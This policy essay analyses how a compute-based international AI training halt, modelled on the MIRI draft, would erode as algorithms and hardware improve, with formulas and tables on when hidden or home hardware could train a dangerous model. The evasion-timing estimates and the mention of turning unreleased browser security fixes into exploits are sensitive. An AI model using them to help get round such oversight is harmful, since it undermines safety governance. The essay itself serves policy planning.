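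A halt could stop factories from making new AI chips, but the existing ones would keep working for years. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is three to six years. The Chip Letter, a chip industry newsletter, cites a report in *The Economist* that the big cloud companies assume four to six years, while others think two to three is more realistic. Much of this dispute is about when a chip stops being worth its space and electricity. Frontier developers move on fairly quickly because they can buy something better. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. A secret group that could not buy newer chips would keep its old ones until they broke, so the commercial figures probably understate how long inspectors would have to worry about existing chips.

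### What a home computer can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best AI models with open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, one point more than OpenAI's o1, which was released less than eight months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

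That measurement is now more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has no newer one for home hardware. If the lag has not changed much, a gaming card in December 2026 can run models that match the best models from late 2025 to mid-2026, at least on benchmarks.

Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, the best of which need far more memory than a gaming card has. These models trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities, where the leading open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Even that lag gives little protection, since Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, already published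 but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Running a model at home is far easier than training one there, mainly because training needs much more memory. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter. Four of those bytes hold a 16-bit working copy of the parameter and a 16-bit gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust it. The other twelve hold three 32-bit numbers: a more exact copy of the parameter and two running averages based on past gradients. For 30 billion parameters, that adds up to 480 gigabytes, the memory of fifteen cards, before counting the intermediate results of each calculation. A hobbyist could keep the excess in ordinary memory or spread it over several cards, but moving the data back and forth slows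 training.

Speed is the other obstacle to training a model at home. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP. A home machine with a third to a tenth of an H100's speed, running at half its own theoretical maximum, would need between 150 and 500 years to do the same. Using the finished model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer needs about 6×10^12 FLOP. A gaming card can produce that answer in seconds.

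Modifying a model is much easier than training one from scratch. Some methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train only a small added set, so a home computer with a gaming graphics card can already modify models it could never have trained.

On NVIDIA's data-center chips, computing speed has doubled about every year and a half, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. A forecast based only on price-performance leaves out this slower growth in memory, so it will tend to predict serious home training too early.

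### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 consumer hardware became more expensive. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. These companies also make the memory for phones, cars and game consoles. Demand for AI chips had already pushed up prices in all of these industries in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That December, an executive at Micron described the gap between demand and supply as the most significant in 25 years in the business.

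Graphics cards, which matter most for running AI at home, also became more expensive in 2026. TechSpot (2026), which tracks card prices in ten countries, reports that prices bottomed out in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) describes a steady rise even though shops have plenty of cards, and suggests that manufacturers may put less memory on some of them. Less memory would restrict home AI use more than a higher price would, because it limits which models fit on a card.

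Data-center computing became more expensive too. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year, while the world's stock of chips was still growing quickly. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce it.

Hardware has stopped getting cheaper, but probably only temporarily. The main cause is a surge in demand, and high prices give memory makers a reason to build more factories. New chips are still much faster than old ones. Price-performance also stalled in 2023 and early 2024, then caught up within about a year. Epoch AI's 49 percent figure can't show whether the current stall is temporary, because its data stop at the end of 2025 and use a single price for most chips.

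Progress may also be slower after the shortage ends, because the easy gains from lower precision are mostly used up and memory, which improves slowly, makes up a large part of an AI chip's cost. Growth of 30 to 50 percent a year seems a reasonable range for planning a halt, though home buyers may fare worse at first.

A halt would also ease the memory shortage, which AI companies' orders caused. A ban on large training runs would reduce those orders, though perhaps not by much at first, since running existing models would stay legal. Memory makers would then have spare capacity for other customers, and powerful home computers could get cheaper sooner than without the halt.

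## Whether progress would continue during a halt

All the rates so far come from years in which companies kept spending more on AI. A halt would end that growth in spending: the largest training runs would stop, investors would have less reason to pay for research, and many researchers would find other work. The danger level would probably keep falling, but more slowly than the compute needed for existing capabilities, which has been falling tenfold a year. How much more slowly depends on where better methods come from. A limit on large training runs will hardly slow their discovery if people find them mainly by thinking and running small experiments, but will slow it a lot if finding them takes more computing every year.

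### Improvements that grow with scale

The older estimate of a threefold yearly fall implies that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the discoveries responsible for that fall. They ran ablations, removing improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it needed without them. The improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for others, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

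They then compared two designs at many sizes. The Transformer, which dates from 2017, is the basis of today's language models. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which it replaced, reads text one token at a time. For each design, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the model's prediction error, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each design. The researchers found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The advantage was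 about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and would reach the thousands by 10^22 FLOP if the curves continue.

Most of the total gain comes from two scale-dependent improvements, the switch to Transformers and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts their share at 91 percent when extrapolated to 2×10^23 FLOP, the group's figure for the largest runs of 2025. The latest version of the paper puts it at 88 percent for 2023 (counting gains in doublings, so that a fourfold gain counts twice as much as a twofold one). The estimate of the total gain is much less stable. It fell from 6,930-fold in the conference version to 3,360-fold in the latest one, and changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can make it as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold.

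If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from two discoveries that grew more valuable as companies trained larger models. A cap on training compute would stop their value from growing. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the total gain shrinks to 155-fold, most of it from the switch to Transformers. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, averages this gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.6-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* averages it over 2017 to 2025 and gets 1.9-fold a year.

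Other small-scale evidence gives similar rates. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete publicly to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach calculates a total gain of 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, or about 2.2-fold with better data and better use of it. Patel and Han, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They found a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7.

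The extrapolation is the weakest part of the MIT study. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho points out that the researchers trained LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and drew conclusions about 10^23. They also ran no experiments on data and left out post-training. LSTMs may look worse than they are, because the field has spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

Scale dependence also explains the threefold estimate better than the tenfold one. The tenfold rate describes later models that match earlier ones with less compute, and nearly all of them are Transformers. An improvement that saves more in large runs should save less as the runs shrink, so it can't be the main reason that small models keep matching earlier, larger ones. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation for the past year's gains, which came without much growth in training compute.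 A halt may also allow much larger experiments than those in these studies. The MIRI draft lets anyone train freely up to 10^22 FLOP, which is a thousand times Patel and Han's largest run.

Forethought, a research organization, takes the MIT results as a reason to worry less about research during a halt. If most improvements need scale, a hard cap on training runs will stay effective for longer than its designers fear, and the case for also restricting research is weaker. Limiting research while computing keeps growing would be much less effective than such a cap. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Forethought says that training runs under the plan would grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. It expects this to fail because larger runs make good ideas hard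 to miss. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one in 2026 might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and a good one by 1,000, which is a large enough gain that somebody would notice it.

Forethought's optimism about caps is justified only if post-training also depends on scale, which Forethought considers likely but unproven. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, rewards a model for its successes, so a model too weak to succeed at all learns little from it. But this doesn't help a halt much if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, because Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with less compute than that and already reasons well.

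### If computing drives research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled what happens to AI progress when computing grows more slowly. They measured ability by time horizon, the length of software task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

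Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A is the quality of the methods, so doubling A is as good as doubling C. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means new ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Training and experimental compute have grown roughly together, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in total research compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The researchers applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, which they call mainly illustrative, a time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years if the model has to succeed 80 percent of the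 time.

They did not model a halt, but their second equation shows what would happen if experimental compute stopped growing altogether. Solving it with E constant gives:

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Here g is the rate of progress when the halt begins. Whitfill and colleagues estimate past progress at 3.5-fold a year, so g = ln 3.5, or 1.25, and they cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If λ is 1, methods improve about 7-fold in the first five years of a halt and 12-fold in ten. If λ is 0.5, they improve 16-fold and 47-fold. If the boom had continued, they would have improved about 500-fold in five years. In this model, progress never stops during a halt, but it averages only 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year over the decade, and most of it comes early.

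This result assumes that research is limited by computing rather than people. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving the growth of compute slows growth in the time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50. Past data can't show how much computing and researchers each contribute, because the same investment paid for both. The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. If that is possible, freezing the stock of chips would not slow progress in the way the equation predicts.

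It is also unclear how soon a halt would have an effect. Whitfill and colleagues expect methods to adjust to a change in computing within months. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guesses that AI progress slows two or three years after growth in computing does. A government planning a halt should probably allow for the longer delay.

### Large improvements from small experiments

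There is good evidence that important methods don't take much computing to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind each original paper. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips that were far slower than H100s. A quarter of the 36 improvements took negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be tested without a full training run.

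Barnett then calculated how many of the improvements researchers could have found under a limit. Capping each project at either the compute used to train GPT-2 (roughly 2×10^21 FLOP) or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Both caps are stricter than the lowest limits in the MIRI draft.

These figures probably understate how much computing a discovery takes. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, and later tests that showed a method still worked in large models. Compute per discovery has also been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, which would bring the median to 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But researchers with less computing would use it more carefully and look for methods that suit small runs. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

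This is easier to reconcile with the MIT results than it first seems. The Transformer became more valuable with scale, but a cap would not have blocked its discovery. By Forethought's account of the MIT figures, it already had about a 91-fold advantage over the LSTM at the scale where its inventors first tested it. A cap would have blocked the 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute, because the old and new rules work about equally well at 10^20 FLOP and researchers had to train many large models to find the mistake.

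In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested a handful of methods on small copies of GPT-2. Three that they expected to work at any scale cut the computing needed by a combined factor of 3.5. Others, which they expected to help only large models, did nothing useful in small ones or made them worse. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates that methods that help only large models account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain from better algorithms. He expects limits on hardware to slow progress without stopping it.

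Tom Davidson, who researches the same question, objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. He noted that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a small experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. This would put secret groups at a disadvantage during a halt. A group with 16 undeclared H100s could find another advance like the Transformer, but it would struggle to check whether a method that looks mediocre in a small model becomes excellent in a large one.

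### What would carry on

Even if nobody discovered anything new, people could make better use of what researchers have already published. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of how much they could gain. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, sorted the 77 records by where their ideas came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster.

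A secret group could therefore gain a lot from careful reading, but only once. Only one of the contest's first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, as the easy borrowing ran out. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes a similar point about fitting software to particular chips. It can save a lot of money at first, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be more than 100 percent busy. That kind of work shortens a training run without reducing its FLOP, so it would make a secret run quicker but leave the danger level unchanged. Web text is also finite, and developers can only filter it so far.

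Open-weight models would remain available as teachers for distillation. During the boom, the teachers improved every few months, and their students improved with them. In a halt the teachers would stop improving, so progress from distillation should diminish over a few years as small models catch up with the best ones released before the halt.

Existing AI systems could also keep doing research. Scher and colleagues write that the MIRI draft would preserve access to current AI applications. Inspectors could hardly tell from a chip's workload whether a model was debugging a website or improving a training method. In the NanoGPT contest, AI systems made modest contributions at first. By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of the ideas as deep. One agent did find a setting that the program had ignored for months without any human contestant noticing.

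The next month, the company Prime Intellect let two commercial coding agents work on a version of the contest where they could change only a few parts of the training method. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and needed 2,930 training steps, 2 percent fewer than the best human result of 2,990. The work took about 14,000 hours of chip time on H200s, a close relative of the H100. Sixteen of these chips could do it in about five weeks, so a group just under the MIRI draft's hardware limit could run such a project without declaring anything.

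People may still do this work more cheaply than AI agents. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1 percent improvement on NanoGPT costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. In preliminary tests, its agents were better value only for budgets somewhere below $3,000. Staff at Anthropic reported a much larger benefit in their daily work. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that surveys there put the speedup in coding at 1.25-fold and, seven months later, at 4-fold. The forecasters think the staff probably overestimate it. Faster coding also doesn't make experiments run faster, and if computing were capped, experiments would be the bottleneck.

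AI assistance might help most with data. Responding to Patel and Han's results, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in data look like ones an automated researcher could find by trial and error. It could train small models on different mixtures of data and keep the best mixture, he suggested. A halt would stop automated researchers from getting much smarter, but running them would keep getting cheaper.

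### Why a late start makes a halt harder

Some people favor halting only when AI reaches human level, because they think it isn't catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level AI could help with safety research. Michael Dickens argues against waiting in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026). He defines human-level AI as AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people.

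On enforcement, he argues that AI good enough to speed up safety research will also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because AI does best at tasks with easily measured results. Progress that once took a team of PhDs might then take one person in a garage with the latest model. Inspectors can watch a few large companies and their data centers, but they would have trouble finding that person.

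Dickens also expects the politics to get harder. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby fiercely against stopping. Leading developers would have to choose between a certain loss of profit and an uncertain catastrophe, and he doubts they could judge the risk fairly under that pressure. Human-level AI might also change society so much that no plan made beforehand would still fit. As a counterargument, he says that the public already dislikes AI and might demand a halt once it starts taking jobs.

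The garage argument is strongest if research is limited mainly by a shortage of skilled people. If it is limited mainly by computing, a group in a garage with a brilliant AI assistant can still run only the experiments its own chips allow. But even then, starting a halt later makes it harder to hold, because there will be better open-weight models to train from and more published methods, and a hidden group will have less far to go to reach a dangerous level. Dickens concedes that governments may take so long to agree that AI has reached human level by the time a halt can begin.

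### Hardware without the AI boom

How many people could afford to reach the danger level depends partly on how much hardware progress would continue during a halt. Some of that progress depends on AI, because high-bandwidth memory, fast links between chips and circuits for 4-bit arithmetic have few other large markets. The MIRI draft would also directly restrict work on better AI chips. Smaller transistors have many other buyers, including makers of phones, laptops, game consoles and ordinary servers. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that AI chips took up about 15 percent of chip factories' capacity. That share has probably grown since then, so losing AI orders would hurt chipmakers more now and might delay their next factories.

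Epoch AI's 2022 trend for graphics cards, in which computing per dollar grew a little over 30 percent a year, is the best guide to progress during a halt. It predates the rush that followed ChatGPT, and video games were then a major source of demand. Growth during a halt therefore seems more likely to be at the bottom of the 30 to 50 percent range. At 30 percent a year, computing would get about 14 times cheaper in ten years, though that estimate may be too high if governments also restrict consumer graphics cards.

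### Three rates for planning

Nobody has measured how fast the danger level would fall during a halt, so the three yearly rates below are judgments. They assume a cap on training compute close to the MIRI draft's, with research into new methods still legal. An effective ban on that research would lower all three.

The low rate of 1.5-fold a year is right if progress mostly needs growing amounts of computing. The annual rate measured at small, fixed scales was about 1.6-fold when research was unrestricted and well funded, and the model with frozen experimental compute gives 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold over a decade.

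The middle rate, 2.5-fold, seems the most likely. It starts from Gundlach's figure of 2.2-fold, which includes better data but not post-training, and adds a little for post-training. It also assumes that help from existing AI systems roughly offsets the field's loss of money and researchers.

Progress would continue at the high rate, fivefold, only if AI systems replaced most of what the boom provided and data and post-training kept improving through small experiments. This is still only half the recent tenfold rate, because the open-weight models used as teachers would stop improving and few companies would keep paying billions of dollars for human-made data. The high rate would be more likely if the halt began at human-level AI than if it began earlier.

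All three are long-run averages. The fall would probably be faster in the first few years, while people worked through the published methods and learned from the last models released, and slower after that. It could also come in jumps. Another discovery like the Transformer, with a 91-fold advantage in its first experiments, would lower the danger level about as much as five years at the middle rate.

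## How far and how fast thresholds would have to fall

Given a yearly rate for the danger level, a little algebra shows when a particular machine could train a dangerous model. Call today's danger level C, and suppose it falls by a factor of a each year. A certain budget buys a machine that can do M FLOP in the longest training run its owner would tolerate, and the speed that this budget buys rises by a factor of h each year. After t years the danger level is C/a^t, and a new machine at the old price can do M × h^t. The machine becomes sufficient when the two are equal:

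M × h^t = C / a^t

t = ln(C/M) / ln(a × h)

The date depends on the logarithm of C, so large changes in C move it relatively little. If the danger level is ten times higher than feared, the machine becomes sufficient ln 10 / ln(a × h) years later. At the middle rate of 2.5-fold a year, with no improvement in hardware, the delay is only two and a half years.

### From sixteen chips to one graphics card

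Under the MIRI draft, anyone could own up to sixteen H100s without declaring them, and that many chips reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented, so two years is a generous estimate of how long anyone would keep one going. Once training a dangerous model takes less than 10^24 FLOP, governments can keep the two-year delay only by lowering the hardware limit as fast as the required compute falls. Scher and colleagues make this point for a threefold yearly fall. Cheaper hardware doesn't affect the result, because the limit is counted in H100-equivalents, which measure computing speed.

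The monitored cluster size, in H100-equivalents, would have to fall from 16 as follows:

| Yearly fall in the danger level | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (low rate) | 10.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 2.5× (middle rate) | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 3× | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 5× (high rate) | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

A good gaming card has very roughly 0.2 H100-equivalents of computing power, which is within MIRI's range for consumer hardware. At the middle rate, the limit would fall below the computing power of one such card in a little under five years.

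The training thresholds would have to fall by the same factors. After five years at the middle rate, the ban would begin at about 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^24, and developers would need approval for anything above about 10^20.

These figures assume a starting danger level of 10^24 FLOP, which is pessimistic because the drafters deliberately set the ban below the point where they expected danger. If the true level is 10^26, about the size of the largest training runs in mid-2026, every limit could stay where it is for five years at the middle rate, or eleven at the low one, before it had to start falling. After that, the limits would have to fall as fast as they would without the safety margin.

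The gaming card, at 0.2 H100-equivalents, can do about 1.25×10^22 FLOP in two years, which is 1/8,000 of a danger level of 10^26 FLOP. The table shows, from the same formula, how many years would pass before a card at the same price could do a dangerous run, first with hardware frozen (h = 1) and then with hardware improving 30 percent a year (h = 1.3). The top row represents a halt that has suppressed most research into new methods.

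| Yearly fall in the danger level | C = 10^26, h = 1 | C = 10^26, h = 1.3 | C = 10^24, h = 1 | C = 10^24, h = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 49 | 20 | 24 | 9.9 |
| 1.5× (low rate) | 22 | 13 | 11 | 6.6 |
| 2.5× (middle rate) | 9.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 3× | 8.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 5× (high rate) | 5.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 10× | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 20× | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If methods keep improving at close to the recent rate of tenfold a year, freezing hardware would delay the date when a gaming card is sufficient by only about five months. If governments manage to hold methods to 1.2-fold a year, freezing hardware would delay that date from 20 years away to 49. Even with no progress in methods, cheaper hardware alone would make a gaming card sufficient in 34 years. A halt meant to last for decades would eventually have to deal with ordinary chips too, however well it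 controlled research.

The table shows when a two-year training run could start, so the model would be finished up to two years later. A group could finish slightly sooner by starting later and training for less time. If the danger level falls threefold a year and hardware doesn't improve, the fastest plan is to wait almost nine months past the date in the table and then train for eleven months, which finishes four or five months sooner than the two-year run.

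### What the formula leaves out

Some omissions make the dates too early. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold the data structures needed to train a model of about 2 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter, and nobody knows whether a model that small could ever be dangerous. M also covers only the final training run. A group that spent nine-tenths of its compute on failed runs and experiments would have a tenth left for the final run, which adds two and a half years at the middle rate. The group would also need good training data.

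Other omissions make the dates too late. A hundred people who pooled their cards would gain five years at the middle rate if slow home internet connections didn't waste most of the computing. The formula also assumes the group trains its model from scratch, but the group could start from an open-weight model and do only post-training. Sixteen H100s reach the MIRI draft's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

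The formula also assumes a fall without jumps. Scher and colleagues worry especially about jumps because these may come with little warning, whereas a steady threefold fall would give governments plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable.

The largest gap is that nobody knows C. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, may already be enough for a superintelligence. A gaming card could do that in six days. The commenter concludes that no plan should depend on enforcing a limit so low, and it is hard to disagree. A halt based on computing power has already failed if C is near 10^20, but if C is 10^28, it would take about 15 years at the middle rate, with hardware frozen, before a gaming card was enough.

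### How MIRI chose its numbers

MIRI wanted to allow the most advanced AI that wouldn't add substantially to catastrophic risk. The curves relating a model's prediction error to its training compute can't show where that limit is, because they hold only for fixed methods and data, and nobody can reliably infer real-world abilities from prediction error.

The drafters describe their thresholds as gambles. Banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence with less compute using the methods and data that existed before the agreement. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers may use only methods on an approved list, which keeps later discoveries out of the larger legal runs. Nobody checks runs below 10^22 FLOP, so that threshold is a bet that such runs are too small to produce a superintelligence, even with methods discovered illegally during the halt.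 That bet becomes riskier each year that secret research continues.

The drafters chose low thresholds partly because current models seemed close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Higher thresholds would be easier to enforce, since a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000, but the drafters gave this little weight. They left training up to 10^22 FLOP unrestricted partly to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident.

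MIRI also allowed for progress during the one to two years it imagined would pass before the agreement took effect. The thresholds rest on methods from mid-2025, about 16 months ago. If the dangerous level of compute has since fallen threefold a year, a ban now would have to start at about 2×10^23 FLOP to be as protective as 10^24 was then. If it has fallen tenfold a year, the ban would have to start at about 5×10^22.

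### Vetoes and a limit that must keep falling

The MIRI draft lets the director-general, who heads its technical body, immediately change the training limits, the monitored cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

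Thirty days is a sensible length for an emergency change to the limits. If someone publishes a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of seven, the director-general can lower the limits the same day, and the two governments have a month to review the evidence. The emergency power is almost useless for the ordinary yearly decline. At the middle rate, the danger level falls about 7 percent in thirty days and halves every nine months, so the two governments would have to agree to halve the limits about 13 times over a ten-year halt.

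A government could keep the old limit without arguing for it, because a proposed change expires unless it is approved. It might have legitimate reasons to do so, since each reduction would affect the two countries' universities and computer owners differently, and the evidence for it might come from the other side's intelligence services. It could also withhold its vote to win an unrelated concession, such as one on trade. Arms control offers limited guidance. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That number could stay the same because a kiloton is always the same amount of energy, whereas the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

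The veto is also useful because it stops either power from raising the limits to train a larger model. Negotiators could keep that benefit and remove most of the problem by writing the decline into the agreement. The thresholds might halve every nine months unless both members voted to stop, so a veto would protect the decline instead of blocking it. That rate matches an older estimate in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months.

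A fixed schedule would lower the limits either too fast or too slowly. If the research restrictions worked, it would needlessly push the limits down into the range of home computers. The MIRI draft provides for testing models trained in the band that needs approval, and the results could be used to correct the schedule. If models trained with the same compute kept scoring the same from year to year, the council would have good grounds to pause the schedule.

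### Counting better methods in the limit

Regulators could instead keep the threshold fixed and multiply each run's FLOP by the efficiency of its methods relative to those of a base year. A run of 2×10^23 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as those of 2025 would then count as 10^24 FLOP and reach the threshold for the ban.

The multiplier would be hard to estimate. Researchers with full access to published results still disagree about whether the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold or twentyfold a year, and two rival governments would have more reason to disagree than researchers do. Regulators could test a new method on small models, but improvements that depend on scale look much weaker in small models than in a large training run. The secret group that the limit exists to stop would also never submit its methods for testing.

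The MIRI draft's list of approved methods is a cruder answer to the same problem. It keeps new methods out of every run above 10^22 FLOP, so the multiplier in those runs should stay close to one. An inspector only has to check whether a piece of training code is on the list, which is much easier than estimating how much better a new method is.

### Limits based on breakout time

Governments could also base a limit on breakout time, the time an actor who abandons the halt would need to build a dangerous model. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way, aiming to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. A September 2026 proposal would apply the idea to AI with a target of two to three years. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a supposed three years might turn out to be one, but even that would leave governments time to react.

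Under such a rule, governments could allow more chips if they rolled back the best models, or keep the models and allow fewer chips. If someone leaked a much better training method, governments might have to restrict both further. They might also delete the parameters of the most advanced models, including GPT-6, under the proposal, because a strong model helps its owner build the next one. Because of this feedback, which uranium enrichment lacks, the last stage of developing a dangerous AI may go faster than the earlier stages.

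This approach exposes a weakness in limits that focus on hidden chips. Under the same speed assumptions as before, a government that expelled the inspectors and took over one large declared data center with 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. To guarantee that the computing alone would take two years, no single actor could control more than 1,600 H100s, while the world has well over ten million running. A real project would take far longer than twelve days because it would also have to do research, prepare data and recover from failed runs, but nobody has a good estimate of how much longer.

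Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They chose to let the chips keep running because they do useful work, and to rely on inspectors to notice a breakout and on other states to act quickly to stop it.

Breakout time is the right quantity to care about, but it would make a poor legal limit. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, while an AI inspector would have to forecast how fast a determined team could make discoveries, which is what forecasters disagree about most. Breakout time seems more useful for helping governments choose simpler limits.

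### Limits on what a model can do

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that depends on the model instead of the computing. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model that has finished pre-training, but not post-training, predicts text it hasn't seen. It is usually quoted as a logarithm, also called the loss:

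L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token at each step. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

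A limit on perplexity suits a long halt because it wouldn't have to fall as pre-training improves. If a better method gets the work of 10^24 FLOP out of 10^23, a training run can stay under a compute threshold, but its loss still falls as much as it would have with the extra compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute. A perplexity limit also avoids part of the usual problem with capability limits, that nobody can measure a model until it exists. Developers can forecast the loss from smaller runs, check it during training, and stop before crossing the limit.

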